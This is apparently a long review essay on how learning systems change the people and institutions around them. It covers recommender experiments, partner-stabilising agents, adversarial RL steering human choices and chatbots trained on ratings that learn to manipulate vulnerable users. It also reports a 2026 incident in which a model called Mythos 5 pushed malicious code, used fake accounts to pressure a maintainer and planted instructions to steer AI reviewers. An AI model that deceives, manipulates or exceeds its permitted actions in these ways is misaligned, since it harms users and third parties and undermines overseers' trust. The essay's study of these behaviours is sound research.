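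These explanations are plausible, but the platforms also differ in what their algorithms promote. A better test would assign people who have just joined a platform to either an algorithmic or a non-algorithmic feed, then swap the feeds after a few months. Some of those who lost the algorithm could have their original list of followed accounts restored. If their views moved back while the views of others who lost the algorithm did not, changes to whom people followed would explain why the effect lasted. The answer matters for rules that let users turn off an algorithmic feed, since turning it off may not undo what the feed has already changed.

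### A reminder to go to bed

The experiments on X, on Meta's platforms and on the YouTube-style site changed what people saw and measured the effect on them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which people's reactions also appear to have changed the recommender. To discourage late-night viewing, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep.

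The platform normally scores each video for each user by how likely she is to watch, like or share it, and shows her the highest-scoring ones. For eight days in 2022, it added a small bonus to the scores of the reminder videos for a random 10% of users. The bonus applied only between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until the user had received one reminder. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who had no bonus.

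The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the bonus, and total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include everyone in the group, although only 18% of them received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. After the campaign ended, total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

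Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos. A system that rarely shows a kind of video gets few reactions to it, and so has little evidence that it should show more. In their account, the reminders, which were meant to reduce late-night viewing, produced reactions that the recommender would not otherwise have seen. The recommender then retrained on those reactions, which made the feed more engaging.

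Several results support this explanation. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommended videos that were about games was 3.9% higher for the group that had received the bonus, at about 4.1 videos in every hundred instead of 3.9, while the share about books was 2.4% lower. The categories that gained most tended to be those the platform had already been showing to fans of celebrity videos. Live streams, which the feed's ranking does not control, gained no viewing time.

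The researchers also considered whether the reminders had simply advertised celebrity content. If they had, people should have become more likely to watch celebrity videos when the platform offered them. People became more likely to watch offered videos in most categories, not mainly in those related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category, but acknowledge that the reminders might instead have made people fonder of the platform in general.

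Other details fit less well. After the campaign, celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by only 0.6%, much less than the share of games, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that people wanted more celebrities. The theory also predicts that the recommender should learn most about people to whom it had previously shown a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. And people who started staying up later may have seen a different mix of videos simply because of the hour, which could change the average mix even if the recommender had learned nothing.

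The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that the campaign increased use for weeks, but weaker evidence that retraining was the reason. The platform could test whether it was by repeating the campaign and excluding some users' reactions to it from the training data. If those users soon returned to their old habits while the others did not, retraining would be responsible.

### Has any deployed recommender gained by changing its users?

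Deployed recommenders can change what people watch, whom they follow and, at least on X, what they think about some political questions. Showing that these changes serve the recommender's objective is harder. People who switched to X's algorithmic feed used the site more than those who did not, and some of their opinions changed, but the change in opinions may not have caused the extra use. The posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, so people may have used the site more because the posts were more engaging. To find out whether changing users made them more valuable to the platform, researchers would have to give changed and unchanged users the same feed afterwards and compare how much they used it.

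Liu and colleagues' results suggest that any benefit would depend on the audience. In one experiment, slanted recommendations kept moderates who had started with a liberal video on the site for 7.3 minutes longer. In another, they led moderates who had started with a conservative video to leave 4.9 minutes sooner. Maximising viewing time would therefore have meant slanting recommendations for the first group but not the second. In both cases, people could have been reacting to the videos on offer, without any change in what they wanted.

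The sleep campaign comes closer to showing a benefit, because use stayed higher after the bonus ended. But if Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender gained by discovering tastes that people already had, which zdgroff distinguished from giving them new ones. Viewing records alone can't always separate the two, since someone who has always liked gaming videos and someone who has just learned to like them may click on the same things. Moreover, the platform's staff chose to promote the reminders, so the recommender did not learn to run the campaign to increase later engagement.

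None of these experiments shows that training selected a recommender's behaviour because that behaviour changed users. The best system to study would be a recommender trained with RL, since its training can credit a recommendation with clicks that come later. Companies use such systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists recommendations among the areas where RL is used in practice, and Google researchers have described an RL system for choosing videos on YouTube. But if people watch more after a platform adopts RL, the new system may just be better at finding videos they already like.

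A more informative experiment would train two otherwise identical recommenders, one with a short horizon and one with a long one. Researchers would look for the long-horizon version to give up clicks early by showing people things they don't yet want, then get more clicks from the same people once their tastes have shifted. They would also have to check that it stops doing this when its training no longer counts the later clicks. A company could run this comparison on its own platform, but outside researchers could not, because they can choose which feed a participant uses but not how the platform trains its recommender.

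Selection could also happen outside the recommender, because companies often test two versions of an algorithm on different groups of users and keep the one that performs better. If a trial lasts several weeks, one version may win because it changed its users in ways that made them use the platform more, even if neither version was optimized for anything beyond the next click. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, an outer loop that copied the best-scoring learners had a similar effect. Luo and colleagues recommend longer trials, because short ones can miss effects like the one their campaign had. Longer trials would help a company notice such effects, but a company that still picked the version with the highest engagement would also be more likely to pick one that gained engagement by changing its users.

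## Do learning agents steer the people and agents around them?

People and other learning agents are usually the least predictable part of an agent's surroundings. They can change what they do from one encounter to the next, often because of what the agent just did, whereas walls stay in place and Tetris pieces fall according to fixed rules. An agent may therefore gain a lot by making their behavior more predictable.

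An RL agent that trains alongside others treats them as part of its environment. When a partner changes strategy, an action that used to bring reward may no longer bring it, although nothing the agent can see has changed. Suppose a car learns over fifty encounters to pass a slower driver on the left. If that driver then starts moving left too, passing on the left leads to a collision. The car could discard its experience and learn again, or it could model how the driver's habits change. It could also drive in a way that gives the driver no reason to change.

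### Rewarding a robot for a steady partner

In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) trained simulated agents to keep a partner's strategy steady. They illustrate the idea with beach volleyball, where it isn't obvious which of two teammates should go for a ball that falls between them. If one always steps back, the other learns to take the ball, and neither has to guess.

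In their experiments, an agent meets the same partner again and again. The partner chooses its next strategy partly in response to what the agent did last time, and the agent never observes that strategy directly. The method has four parts:

1. A neural network reads the record of the last meeting and turns it into a short code, which stands for the strategy the partner will use next.
2. A second network uses the code to predict what will happen in the next meeting and what rewards will follow. The researchers train both networks on the accuracy of these predictions, so nobody has to label the strategies.
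3. The agent chooses its actions using the two most recent codes.
4. The agent earns more reward when those two codes match.

The reward at each step is:

total reward = (1 − β) × task reward + β × stability reward

In most of the tasks, the code was a category, and the stability reward was 0 if the category stayed the same and −1 if it changed. The weight β was 0.5. In a driving task with a 1-point penalty for a collision, a change in the partner's strategy therefore counted as much in any one step as a collision. Training also counted rewards from later meetings, so the agent could learn to act in ways that would keep its partner's strategy the same next time.

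The driving task had three lanes, with a hazard ahead in the middle one. The agent controlled a fast car that had to pass a slow one. If the fast car moved left early enough for the slow car's driver to react, that driver moved right at the next meeting. Otherwise, the slow car's driver cut into whichever lane the fast car had used last time. An agent that always passed early on the left could therefore establish a convention that kept both cars safe.

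Wang and colleagues compared their agent with five others on seven tasks. One of the five could see the partner's true strategy, and another, LILI, modelled the partner but received no reward for stability. The other three were a SMiRL agent, an agent rewarded only for stability, and an agent trained with ordinary RL. The new agent generally did about as well as the one that could see the partner's strategy, and better than the rest. In the driving task, only the new agent learned to avoid every collision.

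The new agent did even better in a communication task, where it had to reach one of three places and only a stationary "speaker" knew which. The speaker sent messages, but in each meeting their meanings had a 50% chance of changing unless the agent went near the speaker. After about 250 meetings, the agent began to detour past the speaker, which kept the meanings stable. It then learned to interpret the messages and outperformed every other agent, including the one that could see the speaker's strategy.

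The designers supplied the reward for stability, so these results do not show that agents stabilise their partners unprompted. Some of the comparisons suggest that they often won't. LILI learned to stabilise the speaker after about 1,250 meetings, but the detour lowered its task reward, and it gave the habit up before the later gains could make up for the loss. In one of the other tasks, Wang and colleagues varied β and found that agents did not learn to stabilise their partner when β was below about 0.4. Those agents also did worse on the task, so a steady partner would have helped them, but the task reward was not enough to make them learn to stabilise it.

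The partners in these experiments followed simple rules written by the researchers, and the agent could keep each partner's strategy from changing by behaving in some fixed way. In most of the tasks, the agent could do equally well whichever strategy the partner settled on. A person may care which strategy they settle on, but the reward doesn't account for the partner's interests. Wang and colleagues say that how to stabilise human behaviour needs further study.

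The measure can also go wrong, because the reward depends on the agent's estimate of its partner's strategy. An agent could in principle earn the reward by avoiding situations that reveal a change in that strategy, much as a SMiRL robot could cover its camera.

### A car that backs up to let someone else go

An agent with a good enough model of people can work out how to influence them without trial and error. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry, Seshia and Dragan, 2016) presents a planner that does this. It predicts how a human driver will respond to each action the car might take, whereas many planners treat other cars as moving obstacles, predict their paths and stay out of the way.

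The model assumes that human drivers choose movements that maximize a reward function, which covers goals such as making progress and avoiding collisions. The researchers estimated this function from examples of human driving. For each plan the car considers, it calculates the driver's best response and scores the plan and response together. It then carries out the first step of the highest-scoring plan and repeats the process.

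One manoeuvre takes place at a crossroads where the car and a human driver have both stopped. The researchers gave the car a reward for getting the human across first:

1. The car considers staying where it is. Its model predicts that the human will keep waiting, because moving forward risks a collision.
2. It considers backing up slightly. The model predicts that the human will now see enough room to cross safely.
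3. The car backs up a little.
4. The human crosses, and the way is clear for the car.

The car reversed as a signal, although nobody had programmed it to. In a small driving-simulator study, people responded broadly as the car's planner predicted. The planner could also get a driver to slow down by moving the car into the lane in front of them.

The car is planning, since it chooses to back up based on how it predicts the driver will react. But the effect on the driver lasts only seconds, so the manoeuvre is a weak example of environment shaping. A fleet that used it every day could have a more lasting effect, because drivers would learn to expect it. The model of how drivers respond would then be out of date.

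### Adversaries that learn to exploit human choice

The crossroads manoeuvre helps both drivers, whereas Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (2020), tested whether RL could steer people towards choices that someone else had picked for them. They first recorded people doing a simple task and trained a neural network to predict each next choice. They then trained an RL agent, the adversary, against this network, which could play far more games than any human volunteer. Finally, they used the adversary on new people recruited online.

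In the first task, participants chose between two options 100 times and sometimes won a reward. The adversary decided before each choice whether each option would give a reward, and its goal was to make people favour one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option, so it couldn't assign more to the target. People still chose the target about 70% of the time.

The adversary did this by placing rewards on the other option when a participant was likely to choose the target, so that the participant would not receive them. Someone who tried the other option 20 times could easily conclude that it rarely gave a reward, although it had as many rewards as the target.

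In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw one symbol and hold back when they saw another. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, but it increased the number of mistakes by almost a quarter. In the third task, a trust game over several rounds, participants chose how much money to invest with the adversary, the amount tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. The researchers trained one version to keep as much money as possible and another to make the two players' earnings equal, and both were effective.

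Unlike the recommender simulations, these experiments provide direct evidence that RL agents can learn to steer real people. But the researchers trained the adversary to produce specific outcomes, so the study doesn't show that an agent with some other task would learn to steer people. The tasks were also brief and artificial, and participants had little reason to guard against being steered. The trust game shows that the same method can serve a fair goal or a selfish one.

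### Learning from the thumbs-up button

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings has a more natural reason to influence people, because its reward comes from them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already gone through safety training. The model held conversations with users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies good or bad. Training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the cycle repeated with the updated model.

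The researchers created four settings in which some harmful replies would earn good ratings:

| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as return to drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | Cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
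| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks, so that the user is more likely to go ahead |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion in a question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, though it behaved badly in some about advice and produced a fair amount of political flattery. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

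Only some of this behaviour changes the user in a way that helps the model later. In the political conversations, the model adapts to an opinion the user already holds. The advice setting is closer to environment shaping because the model gains by changing what the user does. The user acts on the model's advice between messages, enjoys the result and then rates the rest of the conversation more highly. However, Williams and colleagues wrote this reaction into the simulation, and they acknowledge that the setting is unrealistic.

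At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. In a further experiment with the therapy-style chats, only some users did, and the model could read a short description of each user's character. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give everyone else sensible advice.

Training favours a model that encourages harm only with the users who reward it. Suppose 98 in every 100 users give a point for sensible advice and the other 2 give a point for encouragement to do something harmful. A model that always gives sensible advice earns 98 points, one that always encourages harm earns 2, and one that can tell the users apart and gives each what they reward earns all 100. Ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish the third model's behaviour from good personalisation, and an inspector who read ten of its conversations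 at random would have about an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Williams and colleagues found that the result did not depend on exactly how the descriptions of vulnerable and other users differed. The descriptions didn't have to state outright that a user was gullible.

### Training that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy-style chats, even when safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model had become safer.

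The scores were also a poor guide without the safety data. Training on exploitable ratings often barely changed them, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

The other approach used a second language model to read each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried several versions, and many reduced the harm, but none was best in every setting. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users eventually discover that a booking failed, but those who decide against the trip may never learn that the tool was broken.

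The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done during training. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, even when this required misreading the situation. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its reply, so these passages are weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

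None of this required a long horizon, since conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training with up to ten turns was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. In the recommender examples, a short horizon could remove the incentive to change users. It offers less protection when the reward is a user's approval, because flattery and lies can win approval immediately.

The study's main weakness is that its users were language models prompted to be exploitable. It is good evidence about what training will do if some people rate responses as these simulated users did, but not about how many people would.

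### The GPT-4o update

A real case followed within months, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

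OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it noted can favour more agreeable answers. It judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead. The trial itself selected for flattery, because flattery pleases people and the trial favoured the version that pleased them.

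This episode makes Williams and colleagues' concern about ratings much more plausible, but it supports only part of their result. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that isolated the new reward. It also did not report that the model singled out vulnerable users. The agreeable model may just have adapted to what people liked, without making them easier to please next time.

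Later research found similar side effects when the feedback came from an audience instead of one user. Batu El and James Zou, in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Disinformation rose even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The audiences were again simulated, but as in the booking task, a small improvement in the score came with a large increase in behaviour nobody had asked for.

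### Pressure on a software maintainer

In July 2026, a language model tried to deceive a real person to complete a task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well several models could break into simulated computer networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking.

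In the most serious run, Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, failed to solve the challenge by the permitted means. It then submitted a change containing malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so Mythos 5 created fake accounts to press for approval. When others questioned the code, it made its earlier activity look harmless and kept trying, but the maintainer refused to approve the change.

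UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigation found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of the 43 runs with the company's own model.

The targets also included AI systems. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), in five of the eight other Mythos 5 runs that Anthropic examined, the model expected an AI system to review its code and tried to embed instructions to steer the reviewer. One agent also left public messages that offered to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. This is a small case of ecological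 inheritance, which the agent set up through explicit instructions.

UK AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistent pursuit of a hard task. Mistakes in the instructions had also made the task look impossible to complete within the rules in some runs, and nobody had told the models not to deceive people. But Mythos 5 sometimes acted this way even with correct instructions. Like the agents in *AgentGarten*, it could draw on pretraining, so it didn't need thousands of attempts to discover that a reluctant reviewer might give in to pressure from several people.

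A milder case occurred outside testing. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

### Replaying the incident

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", so it may have attacked the maintainer because it thought he was part of the exercise. In work for UK AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run with simulated tools that could not reach the internet.

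Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 hints or explicit statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then let the model continue the task, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

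With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. If its answers reflect what it believed, mistaken beliefs about the maintainer can't fully explain the attacks. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, so an explicit prohibition worked much better than evidence of harm.

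Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that he was an AI agent because his project contained instructions for AI coding tools, which many human programmers use. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid justification. Every one they observed favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue, and Mythos 5 produced more of them than any other model they tested. Like Williams and colleagues, they call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training models to complete tasks by rewarding them causes it, but they did not have enough information about Anthropic's training to show this.

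The replays mainly changed what the model knew about the maintainer, not whether deceiving him would help. To test whether it attacked to get the protected data, researchers could give it the data in advance and see if it stopped. They could also tell it that the target network didn't use the maintainer's software.

### Do newer models do this less?

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

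| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, while the attack rate rose with each newer OpenAI model. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the fall. Järviniemi and colleagues are less sure, because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently in real use.

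Suspicion could distort the OpenAI results in the opposite direction. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely because it thought nobody real was involved, although the attacks were still outside its instructions.

An attack rate of zero isn't always reassuring. When Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 held back, it usually reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 in the runs where it did not attack. A model that holds back for practical reasons might attack more often if the obstacles were easier to overcome.

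Comparing only the runs in which no model mentioned a test would help to distinguish the effect of better training from that of suspecting a test. The comparison would not be conclusive, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Developers could get better evidence from ordinary use by checking what their agents do when a real person rejects the agents' work.

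## How can algorithms reshape markets and institutions?

Mythos 5 put pressure on one software maintainer, but a firm whose algorithm ranks shops or approves loans can influence a whole market, because everyone who depends on its decisions has a reason to respond to them. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls a prediction's influence on what it predicts "performativity". For example, a platform that expects people to like a video displays it prominently, so more people watch it. Similarly, when a traffic app reports a clear road, drivers switch to it and fill it.

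Long before machine learning, economists worried that forecasts could change the outcomes they predict. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because people would act on any forecast that had enough authority. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. Until recently, the standard theory of machine learning left this problem out by assuming that a model has no effect on the source of its data.

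### Learning and steering

Suppose that a platform predicts the chance that a viewer will watch a cooking video, and gives the video a better position the higher the prediction. In this invented example, the position affects what viewers do:

chance of watching = 0.3 + 0.5 × prediction

If the platform starts by predicting 0, 30% of viewers watch. Retraining on their behaviour raises the prediction to 0.3, and 45% then watch. The next predictions are 0.45, 0.525 and about 0.56, and they settle at 0.6, where 60% of viewers watch and the prediction is right on average. Such a model is performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data contain no evidence against the model even if another would do better.

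A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error, when each model's error is measured after people have responded to that model. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if a viewer watches and 0 if they do not.

| Prediction | Viewers who then watch | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45% | 0.27 |
| 0.6 (stable) | 60% | 0.24 |
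| 0.8 | 70% | 0.22 |
| 1 (optimal) | 80% | 0.20 |

The platform does best by predicting that everyone will watch, although one viewer in five doesn't. This prediction would have had an error of 0.4 if viewers had kept behaving as they did at the stable point. But making the prediction causes viewers to behave more alike, so they become easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "learning" to mean fitting a model to people's current behaviour, and "steering" to mean changing that behaviour so that the model does better.

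Ordinary retraining would undo the gain. With 80% of viewers watching, retraining would set the prediction to 0.8, then 0.7, and so on back to 0.6. A learner that only fits the latest data therefore changes viewers as a by-product and never finds the optimum. To find it, the firm has to try different models on real users or work out in advance how people will respond. The firm is then using the learner to optimise, as when a company tests two versions of a feed and keeps the one with more engagement.

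Retraining can also change an institution's surroundings in a way that helps nobody. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a 2018 study of software that tells police where to patrol. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one has 11 recorded offences and the other 10. If the software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and officers record only what they see, that district's lead will grow indefinitely, leaving the police with a worse picture of crime than they started with.

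Some predictions are useful because they change the outcome. Schools across Wisconsin use an early-warning system for pupils at risk of dropping out. If it works as intended, teachers help the pupils it flags, and many of its warnings turn out to be wrong because those pupils stay in school.

### How much can a firm change people?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of a firm's ability to steer:

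P = max over f of [average over u of E dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here u is a person, z(u) is some current fact about her, and z_f(u) is what that fact would be if the firm made the change f to its algorithm. The function "dist" measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance. Performative power is the largest average change in people that the firm could cause with any of the options under consideration.

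At the stable point in the cooking example, the platform could lower the chance of watching from 60% to 30% by predicting 0, or raise it to 80% by predicting 1. Its performative power is the larger of these changes, 0.3, even though it would gain only from the increase. Performative power measures what a firm could do, whatever its motives. It does not measure harm, which Hardt and colleagues say requires a separate argument. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, also rates the strength of an effect separately from its consequences, which may be good or bad.

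Hardt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the most a firm can gain by steering people instead of just learning to predict them is proportional to its performative power. So a firm with no performative power can't do better than predicting people as they are, much as a small farmer has to accept the market price of wheat.

Competition reduces performative power. If viewers split evenly among ten equivalent platforms, a change by one platform reaches a tenth of them, so its power falls from 0.3 to 0.03. If all ten coordinate, their combined power is 0.3 again.

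People's alternatives also limit how much effort a firm can demand from them. Suppose a lender wants to accept applicants with a credit score of at least 60. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, and each point takes 1 unit of effort. The loan is worth 10 units to them and their best alternative is worth 7, so they will put in up to 3 units of effort. With a cut-off of 60, everyone who started at 57 or above is accepted. A lender that foresees this sets the cut-off at 63, so only those who started at 60 or above are accepted. Someone who started at 60 now has to put in 3 units of effort to get a loan she already qualified for, which leaves her no better off than with the alternative.

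In the model, two lenders offering identical loans compete until the cut-off is as low as either can afford, and neither has any performative power left. Real services are seldom such close substitutes. For example, a person whose friends all use one social network can't reach them on another. Institutions may also have options that the model leaves out, such as deception. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) analyses institutions that misdescribe their systems, so that people adapt to one rule but are judged by another.

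### Measuring the effect of position

Measuring the effect of any one change a firm could make gives a lower limit on its performative power. Hardt and colleagues used an earlier estimate from search advertising, where moving an advert from second position to first brought 0.0048 more clicks per appearance. An advert in second position got about 23 clicks per thousand appearances, so the move added about 5, an increase of 21%. The search firm's performative power over these clicks is therefore at least 0.0048.

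This step assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what another clicks on. That is reasonable for search adverts but not for social media. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) models a platform that steers collective action towards a target just by choosing which users observe which others.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how the position of ordinary search results affects their clicks. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their results, and the researchers collected about 57,000 searches over five months. On Google, moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When the researchers combined a lower position with adverts or shopping boxes, the reduction reached 66%.

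The experiment relates to a European competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring Google's own price-comparison service. Google had changed its algorithm so that rival services appeared lower in the results, while its own appeared in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner roughly calculate how such a change could affect a rival. Suppose that 80% of the rival's search visitors come from Google, that 70% of those arrive while the rival is among the top two results, and that the loss at these positions averages 0.8 × 66%. Google could then influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the rival's search traffic. Only the 66% comes from the experiment. The other figures are assumptions, though the 80% share of visitors from Google is close to a figure in the Commission's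 decision.

The experiment is strong evidence that Google could redirect clicks, at least among people like its volunteers. Whether this counts as environment shaping depends on what happens later. Clicks would probably return if Google restored the old order, but a rival that had meanwhile lost its customers or closed might not recover. In the competition case, the company decided to change the ranking. The evidence doesn't suggest that a learning program discovered that demoting rivals would be profitable.

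### Rebuilding the world around a machine

People also change the world so that machines can work in it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this "enveloping", after the robotics term for the space in which a robot can operate. A dishwasher, which would be useless at a kitchen sink, works because engineers built a box around it in which spraying hot water is enough to clean a plate. Agre and Horswill made their simulated cook's job easy in the same way, by designing a kitchen where it could use any whisk.

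When a machine works among people, its envelope can include their behaviour. In 2018, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who sat on the board of a self-driving car company, suggested that companies work with governments to ask people to be lawful and considerate, instead of building AI that could handle every case, such as a pedestrian on a pogo stick. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that self-driving cars had been promised as a way to end road deaths, and that this now seemed to depend on people changing their behaviour.

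The American motor industry faced a similar choice in the 1920s, as the historian Peter Norton recounts in *Fighting Traffic*. People were used to walking anywhere in the street, and many blamed cars for the rising number of deaths. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to require every car to have a device limiting it to 25 miles per hour. Motor interests campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it. Industry groups and motoring clubs also popularised the insult "jaywalker" ("jay" was slang for an unsophisticated country person) and supported laws that confined pedestrians to crossings.

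This history shows that an industry can shift the burden of safety from its machines to the people around them, and that the new rules can long outlast the campaign. The industry did this deliberately, with cars that couldn't learn from data. Self-driving cars could add a feedback loop. If people kept to the crossings, the cars would collect little data about people who crossed elsewhere, and might respond to them less well. Companies would then have more reason to insist that people use the crossings. This feedback loop is conjecture, and the events of the 1920s provide no evidence for it.

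Similar changes have begun on the web. In 2024, the programmer Jeremy Howard proposed that websites publish a file called llms.txt, which describes the site in a form that language models can easily read. Some software companies now do this for their documentation. Many programmers, including the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive, also add instructions for AI coding tools to their projects. These files take little effort to write and leave the pages for human readers in place. The people who write them are doing the optimising, because they want the tools to work well for themselves or their customers. An office that replaced its public forms with a system only AI agents could easily use would be a much stronger case, because people would then have to adapt too.

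Agents can also force an institution to change. Großmann points out that many institutions rely on the effort it takes to submit a comment or an application. Suppose an office can read 200 comments a day, and 5,000 people ask their AI assistants to send one each. Every assistant has done what its user wanted, but the office now has 25 days of reading to do. It might then use AI to read the comments, so citizens' assistants would be writing to the office's software.

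### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many such changes could add up to a permanent loss of human influence, even if no AI system ever tries to take power. People influence economies, states and cultures deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also serve people because they depend on human participation. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and skilled work has a reason to educate them and keep their support, whether or not it holds elections.

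If AI did most of this work more cheaply, that reason would weaken. Deliberate forms of influence would weaken too, because a strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, since firms that insist on close human oversight would lose business to firms that do not. Companies that profit from automation could then spend money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

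Competition selects the firms that depend least on people. No single agent has to optimise for this outcome, since each firm pursues its own profit. The outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments similarly spread policies that changed later conditions, even though each learner was rewarded only for immediate results.

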